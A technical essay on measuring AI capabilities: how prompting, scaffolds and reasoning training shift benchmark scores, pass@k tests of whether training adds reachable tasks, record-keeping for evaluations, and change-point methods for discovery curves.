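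Starace also notes how METR handled this when measuring time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest, and it treats the published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

Some differences between scaffolds may be mostly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test on 15 customer-service tasks in which changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by four tasks. Chance variation in a single trial was about two tasks, so the test can't establish whether the scaffold made a difference.

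According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a scaffold can also change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score. In the runs by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks only in the first scaffold and 21 only in the second, although its two scores differed by less than a point. An evaluator keeping a list of tasks solved at least once would have added those 21 after the second scaffold's run. Each task had only one attempt per scaffold, so GLM-5.3 would probably have solved some of the 21 on a second run with the first scaffold.

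### Reasoning training

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. This comparison is looser than the ones for prompts and scaffolds because GPT-4o is only the likely predecessor of o1, and OpenAI has not said what else differed between them.

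The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a cleaner experiment in January 2025. It trained one of its own base models by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding right answers and giving it no worked solutions to imitate. The trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 71.0% on the same competition, up from 15.6% before the training. The starting weights are known in this case, but the length of the responses changed again because the model learned to write much more before giving its answer.

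### Compute-equivalent gain

A 40-point gain on GSM8K is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on SWE-bench. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They score a model trained with compute C, first without the new technique and then with it. They then estimate the compute C′ at which the same kind of model would reach the second score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

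These estimates use existing results, and most compare a small model that used a technique with a larger model that scored lower without it. On GSM8K, the PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored 29.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, while the one with 540 billion scored 17.9% without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute differs by a factor of 540/62, or about 9. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore improved the score by at least as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have.

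| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on others | GPT-3 models of different sizes |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on GSM8K, over 67 on a letter puzzle | PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size |
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | A comparison between two different families of models |
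| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | GPT-3 models of two sizes |
| Checking each step of the working, not only the answer | About 8 on maths | A straight line between two scores |
| A tree-searching agent (LATS) | Over 10 on short programs, about 400 on a question-answering test | Guesses at the compute behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; for the 400, a line through two points |
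| Further training on cleaned-up scientific text (Minerva) | Over 67 on hard maths, or 1,700 from a fitted line | The 1,700 extends the line beyond the data |

The largest figures come from extrapolation. Suppose that a score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute. A technique that adds g points is then worth a factor of

C′/C = 10^(g/s).

For the agent in the table, Davidson and colleagues used g = 39 and s = 15, with s estimated from a single pair of models, which gives 10^2.6, or about 400. An s of 20 would give about 90, and an s of 10 about 8,000. For Minerva combined with a majority vote over many answers, the same method gives 1.2 million on one benchmark. Davidson and colleagues call some of these numbers implausibly high. They also note that researchers may pick benchmarks on which their technique does well, so an average of published gains probably overestimates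 the gain on an evaluator's own tasks.

The formula breaks down when s is close to zero, meaning that more training compute would hardly help. For example, the compute-equivalent gain from a browser isn't meaningful on tasks that need live web pages, which are the clearest candidates for a total shift. The measure therefore works best for techniques that improve what a model could already do to some extent.

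Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their training compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute. Other benchmarks and a pair of Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, within a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined.

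An S-shaped curve avoids scores above 100%, but it makes the estimate very sensitive near the top. If the curve is logistic and runs from 0 to 100%, with steepness k against the natural logarithm of compute, a rise in score from p to p* gives

ln(C′/C) = (1/k) · [ln(p*/(1 − p*)) − ln(p/(1 − p))].

If raising a score from 50% to 55% takes twice the compute, then on the same curve raising it from 90% to 95% takes 13 times the compute. An error of a point or two in o1's score therefore matters more the closer that score is to the ceiling. Epoch AI also lists other caveats: the curve includes few models, it is uncertain which base model each reasoning model came from, and reasoning models spend longer thinking when they answer.

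### Training or longer thinking

Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning to the training itself and half to the extra thinking. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on and off, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it assumed was the starting point. But even with thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer outputs.

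Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same data and assumption but compared the models at equal output length. He plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens (word fragments) it wrote, and read off what it would have scored with as few tokens as the older model used. The difference between that score and the older model's is the gain from training, and the rest of the newer model's improvement is the gain from longer thinking.

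| Benchmark | Total gain (points) | From training at equal length | From longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

The split is only as reliable as a trend line drawn through a handful of points for one model. It also understates the role of training. Ord (2025) explains in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the training allowed the model to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long.

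The split matters when choosing the unit of effort for a discovery curve. An evaluator who measures effort in attempts sees a large jump when a reasoning model arrives. If the evaluator counts tokens instead, much of that jump shows up as extra effort, just as a second tester's work does on a plot against person-days. The rest is the improvement at equal length, which is between 4 and 9 points in these three cases.

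### How sudden the jumps were

All three methods had forerunners. Researchers had trained models to explain their answers to maths problems in words by 2017, and in 2021 Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before the final answer. SWE-agent took its loop of thinking and acting from ReAct, an earlier scaffold, and its plain command-line baseline from an existing framework. Reasoning training was preceded by STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of 2022, in which a model writes out its reasoning and trains on the attempts that reach the right answer.

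The methods also have intermediate versions with intermediate scores. For one version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, combining the results of Kojima and colleagues with those in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) gives this list:

| Prompt | Score on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
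| A longer wording found by automatic search | 82.0% |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0% |

Wei and colleagues published the method in the last row in January 2022, months before anyone reported the single-sentence prompts above it, so an evaluator who followed the literature would have gone from 33.8% straight to about 93%. Improvement then continued on harder tests. On GSM8K, sampling many chains of thought and taking the most common answer raised PaLM's score from 56.9% to 74.4%.

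Changes to SWE-agent's design didn't raise its score steadily either. It scored 18.0% on the 300 tasks with its search commands, 15.7% without them, and 12.0% with a clumsier search tool that showed results one at a time. With the clumsier tool, the model would look through every result until its budget ran out. Someone who had tried that tool first might have concluded that search commands lower the score.

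Gains from reasoning training look the smoothest to the developer. In the chart that OpenAI published with o1, as Ord reads it, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, and a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised it from about 20% to 80%. Both lines are nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's staff could watch the score climb for months, while everyone else saw the gain all at once when the company released the model.

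These developments were gradual, but they produced sudden jumps in measured scores when teams adopted them. The size of the jump depends on the team's previous method and how many intermediate versions it tried. A team that switched from retrieved files to SWE-agent would have recorded a jump of 15 points on the 300 tasks, while a team already using a command line would have recorded 7.

An elicitation method may work only on models above a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the GSM8K score of the PaLM model with 8 billion weights from 4.9% to 4.1%, but tripled the score of the 62-billion version. According to Wei and colleagues, the small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. An evaluator who dropped the method after testing it on a small model would have missed the largest gain of 2022, so failed methods are worth retrying on each new model.

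The choice of score can make a threshold look sharper than it is. Suppose each problem has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a better prompt raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 95%. The share of problems solved then rises from 0.8^10, or 11%, to 0.95^10, or 60%. A score that gave credit for each step would rise by 15 points instead of 49. A similar effect probably explains part of the chain-of-thought result. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers on GSM8K and judged 46% of the chains of thought almost correct, apart from a slip such as a calculator error or one missing step, but GSM8K scoring gives no credit for almost correct work.

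An evaluator's list of solved tasks is also an all-or-nothing score. If a task counts as solved only when the system succeeds in at least half of its runs, a new prompt that raises the success rate on many tasks from 45% to 55% will add them all to the list at once. Also recording each task's success rate would show how close those tasks already were to the threshold.

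## Telling faster discovery from newly reachable tasks

When the step-by-step prompt took one version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, either the rate of discovery or the total number of reachable problems could have changed. If the plain question gave the model a 17.7% chance on every problem, eight attempts at each would have solved about 79% of them, and the new prompt only reduced the number of attempts needed. If the model instead always solved the same 17.7% of the problems and never the others, more attempts would have added nothing, and the new prompt made more problems reachable. To find out which happened, an evaluator has to give the old method many more attempts and see whether it catches up. The answer may differ between techniques.

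### Giving the old method more attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k independent attempts. If a system solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and pass@k is the average of this over all the tasks. For small p the expression is close to 1 − e^(−pk), which is the Goel–Okumoto curve for a single task, with p as the detection rate and attempts as the unit of effort. A pass@k curve is therefore a discovery curve for one fixed method.

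Results from exactly k attempts are noisy, so researchers usually run a larger number n and count the successes c. They then work out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The model must choose its words with some randomness, or every attempt will produce the same answer.

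If the technique only changed the rates, the two curves start apart at k = 1 and meet as k grows. If it made new tasks reachable, a gap remains however large k gets. The curves can also cross, which means the new method cannot solve some tasks that the old one could.

### Reasoning training under the test

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. For mathematics, they compared base models with the same models after this training, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They used six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, and gave the models up to 128 attempts per problem on some and up to 1,024 on others, including AIME.

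The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming tasks and maths problems with pictures.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it along the way. These are its scores on competition problems that it had not trained on:

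| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The one-attempt score nearly tripled, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 5 points. But on an easier benchmark, pass@256 was one point above the base model's after 150 training steps, and three other training algorithms left pass@256 on the competition problems level with the base model's or slightly above it.

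The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about fifty programming problems, another trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved. This looks like a change in how often the models solve problems that were already reachable, with some problems lost.

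### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with 64% probability. A high pass@1024 could therefore in principle come from luck.

Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to hard problems, those it solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them, and the trained model had sound reasoning for 23. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had solved 7 hard problems among these. One was ambiguous, and the base model's reasoning was sound on 5 of the other 6, compared with 4 of 6 for the trained model.

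Luck would matter most on these problems, and it explains few of the successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results support the same conclusion, and nobody has to read the reasoning to check them, because a program seldom passes a full set of tests by accident.

### Prolonged training and the 2026 results

The main reply came later in 2025 from ProRL, a paper on much longer reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *AuXSpec* (2026), ProRL reported that such training does expand the set of solvable problems, especially where the starting model is weak. The method combines more training steps, a wide range of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model, an earlier copy that the training keeps the new model close to.

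*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a run of this kind on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The run used about 136,000 problems and 16,000 GPU-hours. One-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points on maths and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The large gain on puzzles fits the idea that prolonged training helps most where the model starts out weak, but one-attempt scores don't measure whether the base model would have caught up given more attempts.

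*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL, with their starting models on physics and maths. All the starting models could already write long chains of thought. On each of the four problem sets, problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points to the one-attempt score, after subtracting those that only the starting model could solve.

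Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved in the first eight attempts. The starting models got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. Of the other 34, 22 dropped out when Yang generated the answers again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer. The last 3 showed a real difference in physics, as did 2 of the 23 problems outside the group of 121.

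An evaluator who gives the old method more attempts but cuts each one off early could also mistake slow reasoning for inability. Yang picked problems on which trained models outscored the starting models within a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. At the token limit used in its training, the ProRL model's entire gain on physics came from finishing within the limit.

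*AuXSpec*, by contrast, suggests that training can make new problems reachable. In it, a model with 27 billion weights writes formal specifications of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts, the starting version solved 85.7% of the problems and the trained version solved 96.3%. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting version did not, and missed one that the starting version solved. It solved 88.2% within eight attempts, so if training had only made discovery faster, the speed-up would have to be more than thirtyfold.

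Both kinds of change can happen in a single training run. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the average fell despite these gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two benchmarks.

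Some of those gains could still be noise. If a problem's success rate never changed and c successes turn up in two batches of 256 attempts, the chance that all of them fall in the second batch is

C(256, c)/C(512, c).

This probability is 50% for one success and 3% for five. A single success after 256 failures is therefore almost no evidence of whether training helped.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training, describes a team that used this test to decide to cancel a planned longer run. In 64 attempts, the base model had solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The account calls the result decisive for the team's own system but notes that the test did not cover the ProRL recipe. The evidence was enough to justify saving some computing time, but 30 problems and 64 attempts would be much too few to support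 a claim that a dangerous task is out of reach.

| Comparison | Problems | k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 450 steps | Competition maths | 256 | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, standard method (GRPO) | AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, training weighted towards unsolved problems | AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| *What Broke & Why* | 30 problems | 64 | 20 solved | 19 solved |
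| *AuXSpec* | Program specifications | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

In the two AIME comparisons, the gap from the base model is only two and three problems out of 30. *AuXSpec* has the clearest gap, on a more specialised task than school mathematics. It is plausible that reinforcement learning mostly speeds up discovery where the base model has trained on many similar problems, and can add more elsewhere.

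### Whether training elicits or teaches

A dispute about post-training, all the training that follows a model's initial learning from a mass of text, underlies these comparisons. The AI newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from Interconnects, compares a base model to a Formula 1 car, whose team keeps the same chassis and engine all season but gains a lot of speed by improving everything around them. On this view, post-training brings out and strengthens behaviour already in the base model. The essay's main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat training on millions of worked solutions, which would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch.

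Other results fit this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it. The untrained model solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times on each. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Karan and Du roughly matched the performance of reinforcement learning without any training, by resampling a base model's answers in a way that favours likely ones.

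There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards the model's own successes, so a problem that the model never solves provides nothing to reward. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a typical training group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's answers less varied, so it may stop producing the rare right answer before training can reinforce it.

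That argument treats each problem separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models in an artificial world where they had to switch to another action after a failure. Successes under any one rule strengthened a mechanism shared by all the rules. Models with enough successes learned to switch and carried this over to other rules, while those with too few kept their old behavior. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single training run could mislead in either direction.

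Training can also use information that did not come from the model's own successes. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions stayed clearly above its base model's curve at every k. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved before, once the training rewarded partial progress. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which a model that had the separate skills but had never seen them combined learned combinations that carried over to new cases.

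Both sides can accept most of this evidence, because a model that learns to combine two skills it already has may solve problems that it practically never solved before. It is more useful for an evaluator to ask how many attempts the old model would have needed to solve them.

### The same test for prompts and scaffolds

Prompts are the easiest technique to test because the weights stay the same. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples. The models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but with enough attempts they also produced correct reasoning on hard problems. Such reasoning does not always require worked examples, which suggests that adding them mainly makes it more frequent.

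But at least some of the prompts still asked for step-by-step reasoning, so this does not test chain-of-thought prompting as a whole. A cleaner test would give the model the bare question several hundred times and count the attempts in which it wrote out its working. If it sometimes did, and those attempts succeeded about as often as prompted ones, then the prompt only changed how often the model wrote out its working.

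Scaffolds differ because their tools give the model new actions, so the gap can never close on a task that truly needs the tool. Some tasks that seem to need a tool can be solved without it. A model that has to fix a bug without running the code can still write a hundred different fixes, and one may pass the tests. If the answer is a short number on a web page the model cannot read, the model may eventually guess it. The evaluator then has to decide whether a guess counts, and for most purposes should check how the model reached its answer.

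The comparison should also account for token use. If a run in the scaffold uses as many tokens as twenty direct answers, the old method should get twenty answers for each run. Even then, a single budget may not adequately describe the test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured agents by both the number of runs and the number of turns allowed in each. Agents trained over many turns stayed ahead of their base models as the number of runs grew, unlike the models that Yue and colleagues had tested on single answers. But when Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of runs at eight and cut the number of turns, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

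The trained agents chose better actions after mistakes, but not in general. In a simple grid game, the trained agent chose the better action from the same position only 43% of the time, but this rose to 66% after a deliberate mistake. It finished 51% of the games with a deliberate mistake, compared with 39% for the base model. Recovering from mistakes takes extra turns, which is one likely reason why an evaluation with a short turn limit can miss some or all of the improvement.

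Running a base model in a scaffold several times also shows how unsteady its abilities are. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such model solved 7.38% of a benchmark's tasks in a single run and 24.20% at least once in eight runs, but solved no task every time.

### When rates differ by orders of magnitude

The test works cleanly only if more attempts can settle the matter within the budget. Real detection rates span orders of magnitude, and some are too low for any realistic budget. Consider a task that the old method solves once in a million attempts. The chance that it turns up in 10,000 attempts is

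1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

A new method that raises the success rate to one in a hundred attempts will probably solve the task within the first hundred. Any realistic campaign would record this as an increase in the total number of reachable tasks, although in principle only the rate changed.

Suppose that the earlier evaluator's thirty extra tasks, which took the total from 40 to 70, were all of this kind. Ten thousand attempts at each with the old method would have found 0.3 of them on average, with a 74% chance of finding none. A hundred attempts at each with the new method would find 19. To find as many with the old method, the evaluator would need about a million attempts per task. At ten cents an attempt, that comes to $100,000 per task, or $3 million for all thirty.

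Small gains per step can produce differences that large. On a 20-step task, raising the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 80% takes the success rate from about one in a million to one in 87. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in real agents. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost the same probability as its own, but whole successful runs were much less likely under the base model than under the trained one.

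A wide spread of rates also makes the discovery curve misleading before any change of method. Imagine 60 tasks with success rates spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one in a million to certainty. Then suppose that a new method multiplies every rate by 100, up to the limit of certainty. This is purely a change of rates, and the expected numbers of tasks solved are:

| Attempts per task | Old method | New method |
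|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| 1,000 | 32.5 | 52.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.5 | 59.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 59.0 | 60.0 |

After 1,000 attempts at each task, the old method has found 33 tasks and could still find 27 more. Each tenfold increase in attempts would find about ten of these until few were left. But the last 100 attempts at each task add less than half a task in total, so the curve looks nearly flat, and a model with a single rate would estimate a total not far above 33. When the new method then finds about 20 more, the gain looks like a higher ceiling.

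Any cut-off between reachable and unreachable tasks therefore depends on the budget. Zhou classes a problem as out of reach if 256 attempts have at most a 40% chance of solving it, which means a success rate below about one in 500 per attempt. A problem with a rate of one in a thousand falls into that class, but 1,024 attempts would more likely than not solve it. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even words picked at random would eventually form a correct solution. With no limit on attempts, every task that needs only a written answer would therefore count as reachable. A useful total counts only the tasks that the available methods can be expected to solve within a stated budget.

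### What to write down

A bare statement that a task was unsolved leaves out most of what the next evaluator needs. The record should give the model version, prompt, tools and randomness setting, together with the number of attempts, the limits on each one and the number of successes. Here is an invented record for one task:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 200 |
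| Limit on each attempt | 50 turns, 64,000 tokens | 50 turns, 64,000 tokens |
| Successes, with the solution read and found sound | 0 | 6 |
| Success rate per attempt | Below 1.5%, with 95% confidence | About 3% |

The 1.5% limit comes from the standard approximation that, after n attempts without a success, the success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. By the test Chen and colleagues used, there is only a 1.5% chance that all six successes would come from the new scaffold if both scaffolds had the same success rate. The new scaffold is therefore probably better on this task, but the record doesn't show that the old one could never solve it. Lowering the old scaffold's limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts without a success.

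How many attempts an evaluator should make depends on who might use the system. A user who can recognise a right answer and make 10,000 attempts could expect ten successes on a task with a success rate of one in a thousand, while an evaluator who stopped at 200 would probably have seen none. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones gains much less from repetition, so the evaluator should also record whether success is easy to check. The evaluator can then describe a task as "not solved in 200 attempts with these two scaffolds" instead of "cannot be solved".

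## Finding and estimating a jump after it has happened

A record of attempts shows which tasks a new scaffold helps with. The evaluator also needs the change-point τ to estimate how far the whole discovery curve shifted and whether the rate or the total changed. Recording τ when the change happens is the surest way to know it.

### Starting from a log

Each entry in the log should give the date, the effort spent so far and what changed, such as a new prompt, tool, scaffold or model version. The evaluator should write the entry before seeing the results that follow, because once solutions start to arrive quickly, it is tempting to relabel a minor edit as a change of method.

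With τ in the log, the rest is ordinary curve fitting. Suppose the evaluator counts new solutions each day. A model gives an expected number μ for each day, which is m(t) at the end of the day minus m(t) at the start. If n is the number actually found that day, the log-likelihood of the whole record is

ln L = Σ (n·ln μ − μ − ln n!),

summed over the days. The evaluator finds the parameter values that make this as large as possible under each model. With no change there are two parameters, a and b. A rate shift or a total shift adds one more, and the general model adds two.

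An extra parameter always improves the fit a little, even when nothing changed. If τ is known and there are many finds, one unneeded parameter raises 2·ln L by more than 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a larger rise is reasonable evidence of a shift.

Even with a good log, a team may adopt a scaffold on Monday and only get it working properly on Thursday, so it is worth trying a few dates after the logged one. A team that logs thirty changes and tests each at the 5% level should also expect one or two false breaks, so it should decide in advance which few changes count as major.

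### Searching for an unknown date

Without a log, the evaluator can treat every day as a candidate for τ, fit the other parameters for each candidate, and keep the day with the highest likelihood. This is easy to compute, but the usual theory for judging the result no longer applies.

When the exact time of each find is known, the log-likelihood is the sum of ln λ(t) over the finds, minus the expected total m(T) at the end of the record. Moving τ past a find switches that find between the old rate and the new one, so the log-likelihood jumps. In standard theory, the margin of error comes from how sharply the likelihood curves near a smooth peak. Here the peak is at the edge of a step, so it has no useful curvature.

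Exact times can also make the likelihood infinite. Put the break a tiny interval δ before the last find, with R faults still to find, and set the new detection rate to 1/δ. The modelled rate at the last find is then

R/(e·δ),

which grows without limit as δ shrinks. The large rate costs little elsewhere, because the model can never expect more than R further finds. Maximum likelihood would therefore always report an enormous burst just before the last find, whatever the data looked like.

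Daily or weekly counts remove this problem, since the probability of a count cannot exceed one. Keeping candidate change points away from both ends of the record also helps, because a model with a break two days before the end can fit almost any data in those two days.

Another option is least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the observed counts. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, chose it because the maximum-likelihood equations can be complicated. But when the counts are cumulative, one lucky week raises the total for every later week, so it can look like a lasting change. Fitting the number found each week instead avoids most of this problem.

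### Breaks in data that have none

A search will always return a best date, even for a record with no break. In the rate-shift formula, the exponent after the change is −b1·τ − b2·(t − τ). If b1 and b2 both equal b, this reduces to −bt, which doesn't depend on τ. Every value of τ then gives the data the same probability, so τ is not identifiable, however much data there is.

The threshold of 3.84 depends on each parameter having a true value for its estimate to settle around. If there was no break, τ has no true value, and the search picks the date at which chance variation looks most like a shift. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real false-alarm rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%. In the textbook case, with one parameter that may shift and a search over the middle 70%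 of a long record, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to roughly 8.7.

Elicitation records are short, and it is safer to work out a threshold for each one by simulation:

1. Fit the model with no break.
2. Use it to generate a thousand artificial records of the same length.
3. Run the complete search on each record and note the largest rise in 2·ln L.
4. Take the value that only 5% of the artificial records exceed.

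The simulation can also include finds that arrive in clumps, which the textbook threshold ignores.

Penalties for extra parameters offer a quicker guard. With k parameters and n observations, the two usual scores are

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L and BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L,

and the model with the lower score wins. A rate shift at an unknown date adds two parameters, the new rate and τ. With 60 daily counts, it must therefore raise 2·ln L by 4 to win on AIC and by 8.2 to win on BIC. The BIC figure happens to be close to the textbook threshold for a search. AIC is too lenient here, because it charges for τ as for any other parameter even though searching over τ gives chance many more opportunities.

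### Two software records

Papers on change-points often reuse two old records of software failures. As Huang and Lyu describe them, one comes from a database program of about 1.3 million lines, in which testers removed 328 faults over 19 weeks. The count reached 358 after much longer testing. The other comes from a real-time command and control system of about 21,700 instructions. Nine programmers removed 136 faults in 21 weeks of testing, and the count reached 188 after three and a half years.

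The eventual counts make these records valuable. Most curves face judgement only on the data used to fit them, while here a fitted total can be compared with what testers later found. Zhao and colleagues did this for their own change-point model, Huang's, and several curves without a break. They put the break at week 6 in the first record and week 8 in the second. Their measure of error is

|M − a|/M,

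where M is the eventual count and a the fitted total. Most of the errors they printed do not follow from this formula and their own fitted totals, so the table gives both.

| Record and model | Break? | Fitted total | Error from the formula | Error as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First record, 358 eventually** | | | | |
| Zhao and colleagues | Week 6 | 374 | 4.5% | 7.76% |
| Huang | Week 6 | 398.1 | 11.2% | 11.20% |
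| Yamada's S-shaped curve | No | 374.1 | 4.5% | 17.76% |
| Goel–Okumoto | No | 760.5 | 112.4% | 34.36% |
| **Second record, 188 eventually** | | | | |
| Zhao and colleagues | Week 8 | 140 | 25.5% | 17.8% |
| Huang | Week 8 | 139.7 | 25.7% | 25.71% |
| Yamada's S-shaped curve | No | 200 | 6.4% | 47.76% |
| Logistic curve | No | 154.2 | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| Goel's generalised curve | No | 200 | 6.4% | 56.8% |

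The printed and recalculated figures agree only for Huang's model. In the printed column, the model Zhao and colleagues proposed is the most accurate on both records. After recalculation, it ties with Yamada's curve on the first record, and the two change-point models are the least accurate on the second.

In the first record, the Goel–Okumoto curve estimates more than double the true total, and both change-point models come far closer. But Yamada's curve estimates 374 with two parameters and no break. The break at week 6 may only reflect the slow start of an S-shaped curve, and we can't tell from the fitted totals which description is right.

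The second record should worry an evaluator more. When testers had found 136 faults, the change-point models estimated a total of 140, so a manager relying on them would have thought the work was 97% done. It was only 72% done, because 52 faults were still to come. The models fit the test record closely, with R² values above 0.99, which again shows that a close fit to cumulative counts is little evidence of how many faults remain.

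The curves with a total of 200 don't deserve much credit for their accuracy either, because three separate fits in the paper give exactly 200, which looks like an upper limit in the fitting program. The logistic curve's total of 154 shows no sign of such a limit and is still closer to 188 than 140 is. Conditions may also have changed again in the years after the main test, in which case no curve fitted to the first 21 weeks could have been expected to reach 188.

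Zhao and colleagues treat the two break dates as known, reasoning that a project can track its changes of strategy and staffing. But they give no log entry for either date. They take the dates from earlier papers, all written with the finished records available, and say only that the breaks "maybe" lie around those weeks. A tester in week 9 of the second project would have had one week of data after the supposed break and no published estimate of its date.

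They also ran a more demanding check, in which they fitted each model to the data up to a certain week, predicted the later count, and repeated this with later cutoffs. An evaluator should do the same, since a real forecast can use only past data. They report that their model's error shrank towards zero faster than the errors of the curves without a break. But they had taken the break date from the finished record, which gave their model an advantage over any real forecast. A fair version would repeat the search for τ each week, using only the data up to that week.

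### Five days after a change

The time the evaluator with forty tasks would need to detect a change depends on when the change happens. By day 60, with a = 40 and b = 0.05, about 2 tasks remain, and the expected number of finds over the next five days is 2 × (1 − e^(−0.25)), or 0.4. If a new scaffold raises the total to 70, about 32 tasks remain and the expected number rises to 7.1. If it instead quadruples the detection rate without changing the total, the expected number is 1.3.

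Suppose the evaluator wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. Finds follow a Poisson distribution, so on day 60 the alarm should go off at three or more finds in five days. On day 10, when 24 tasks are left and 5.4 finds are expected even without a jump, it should go off at twelve or more.

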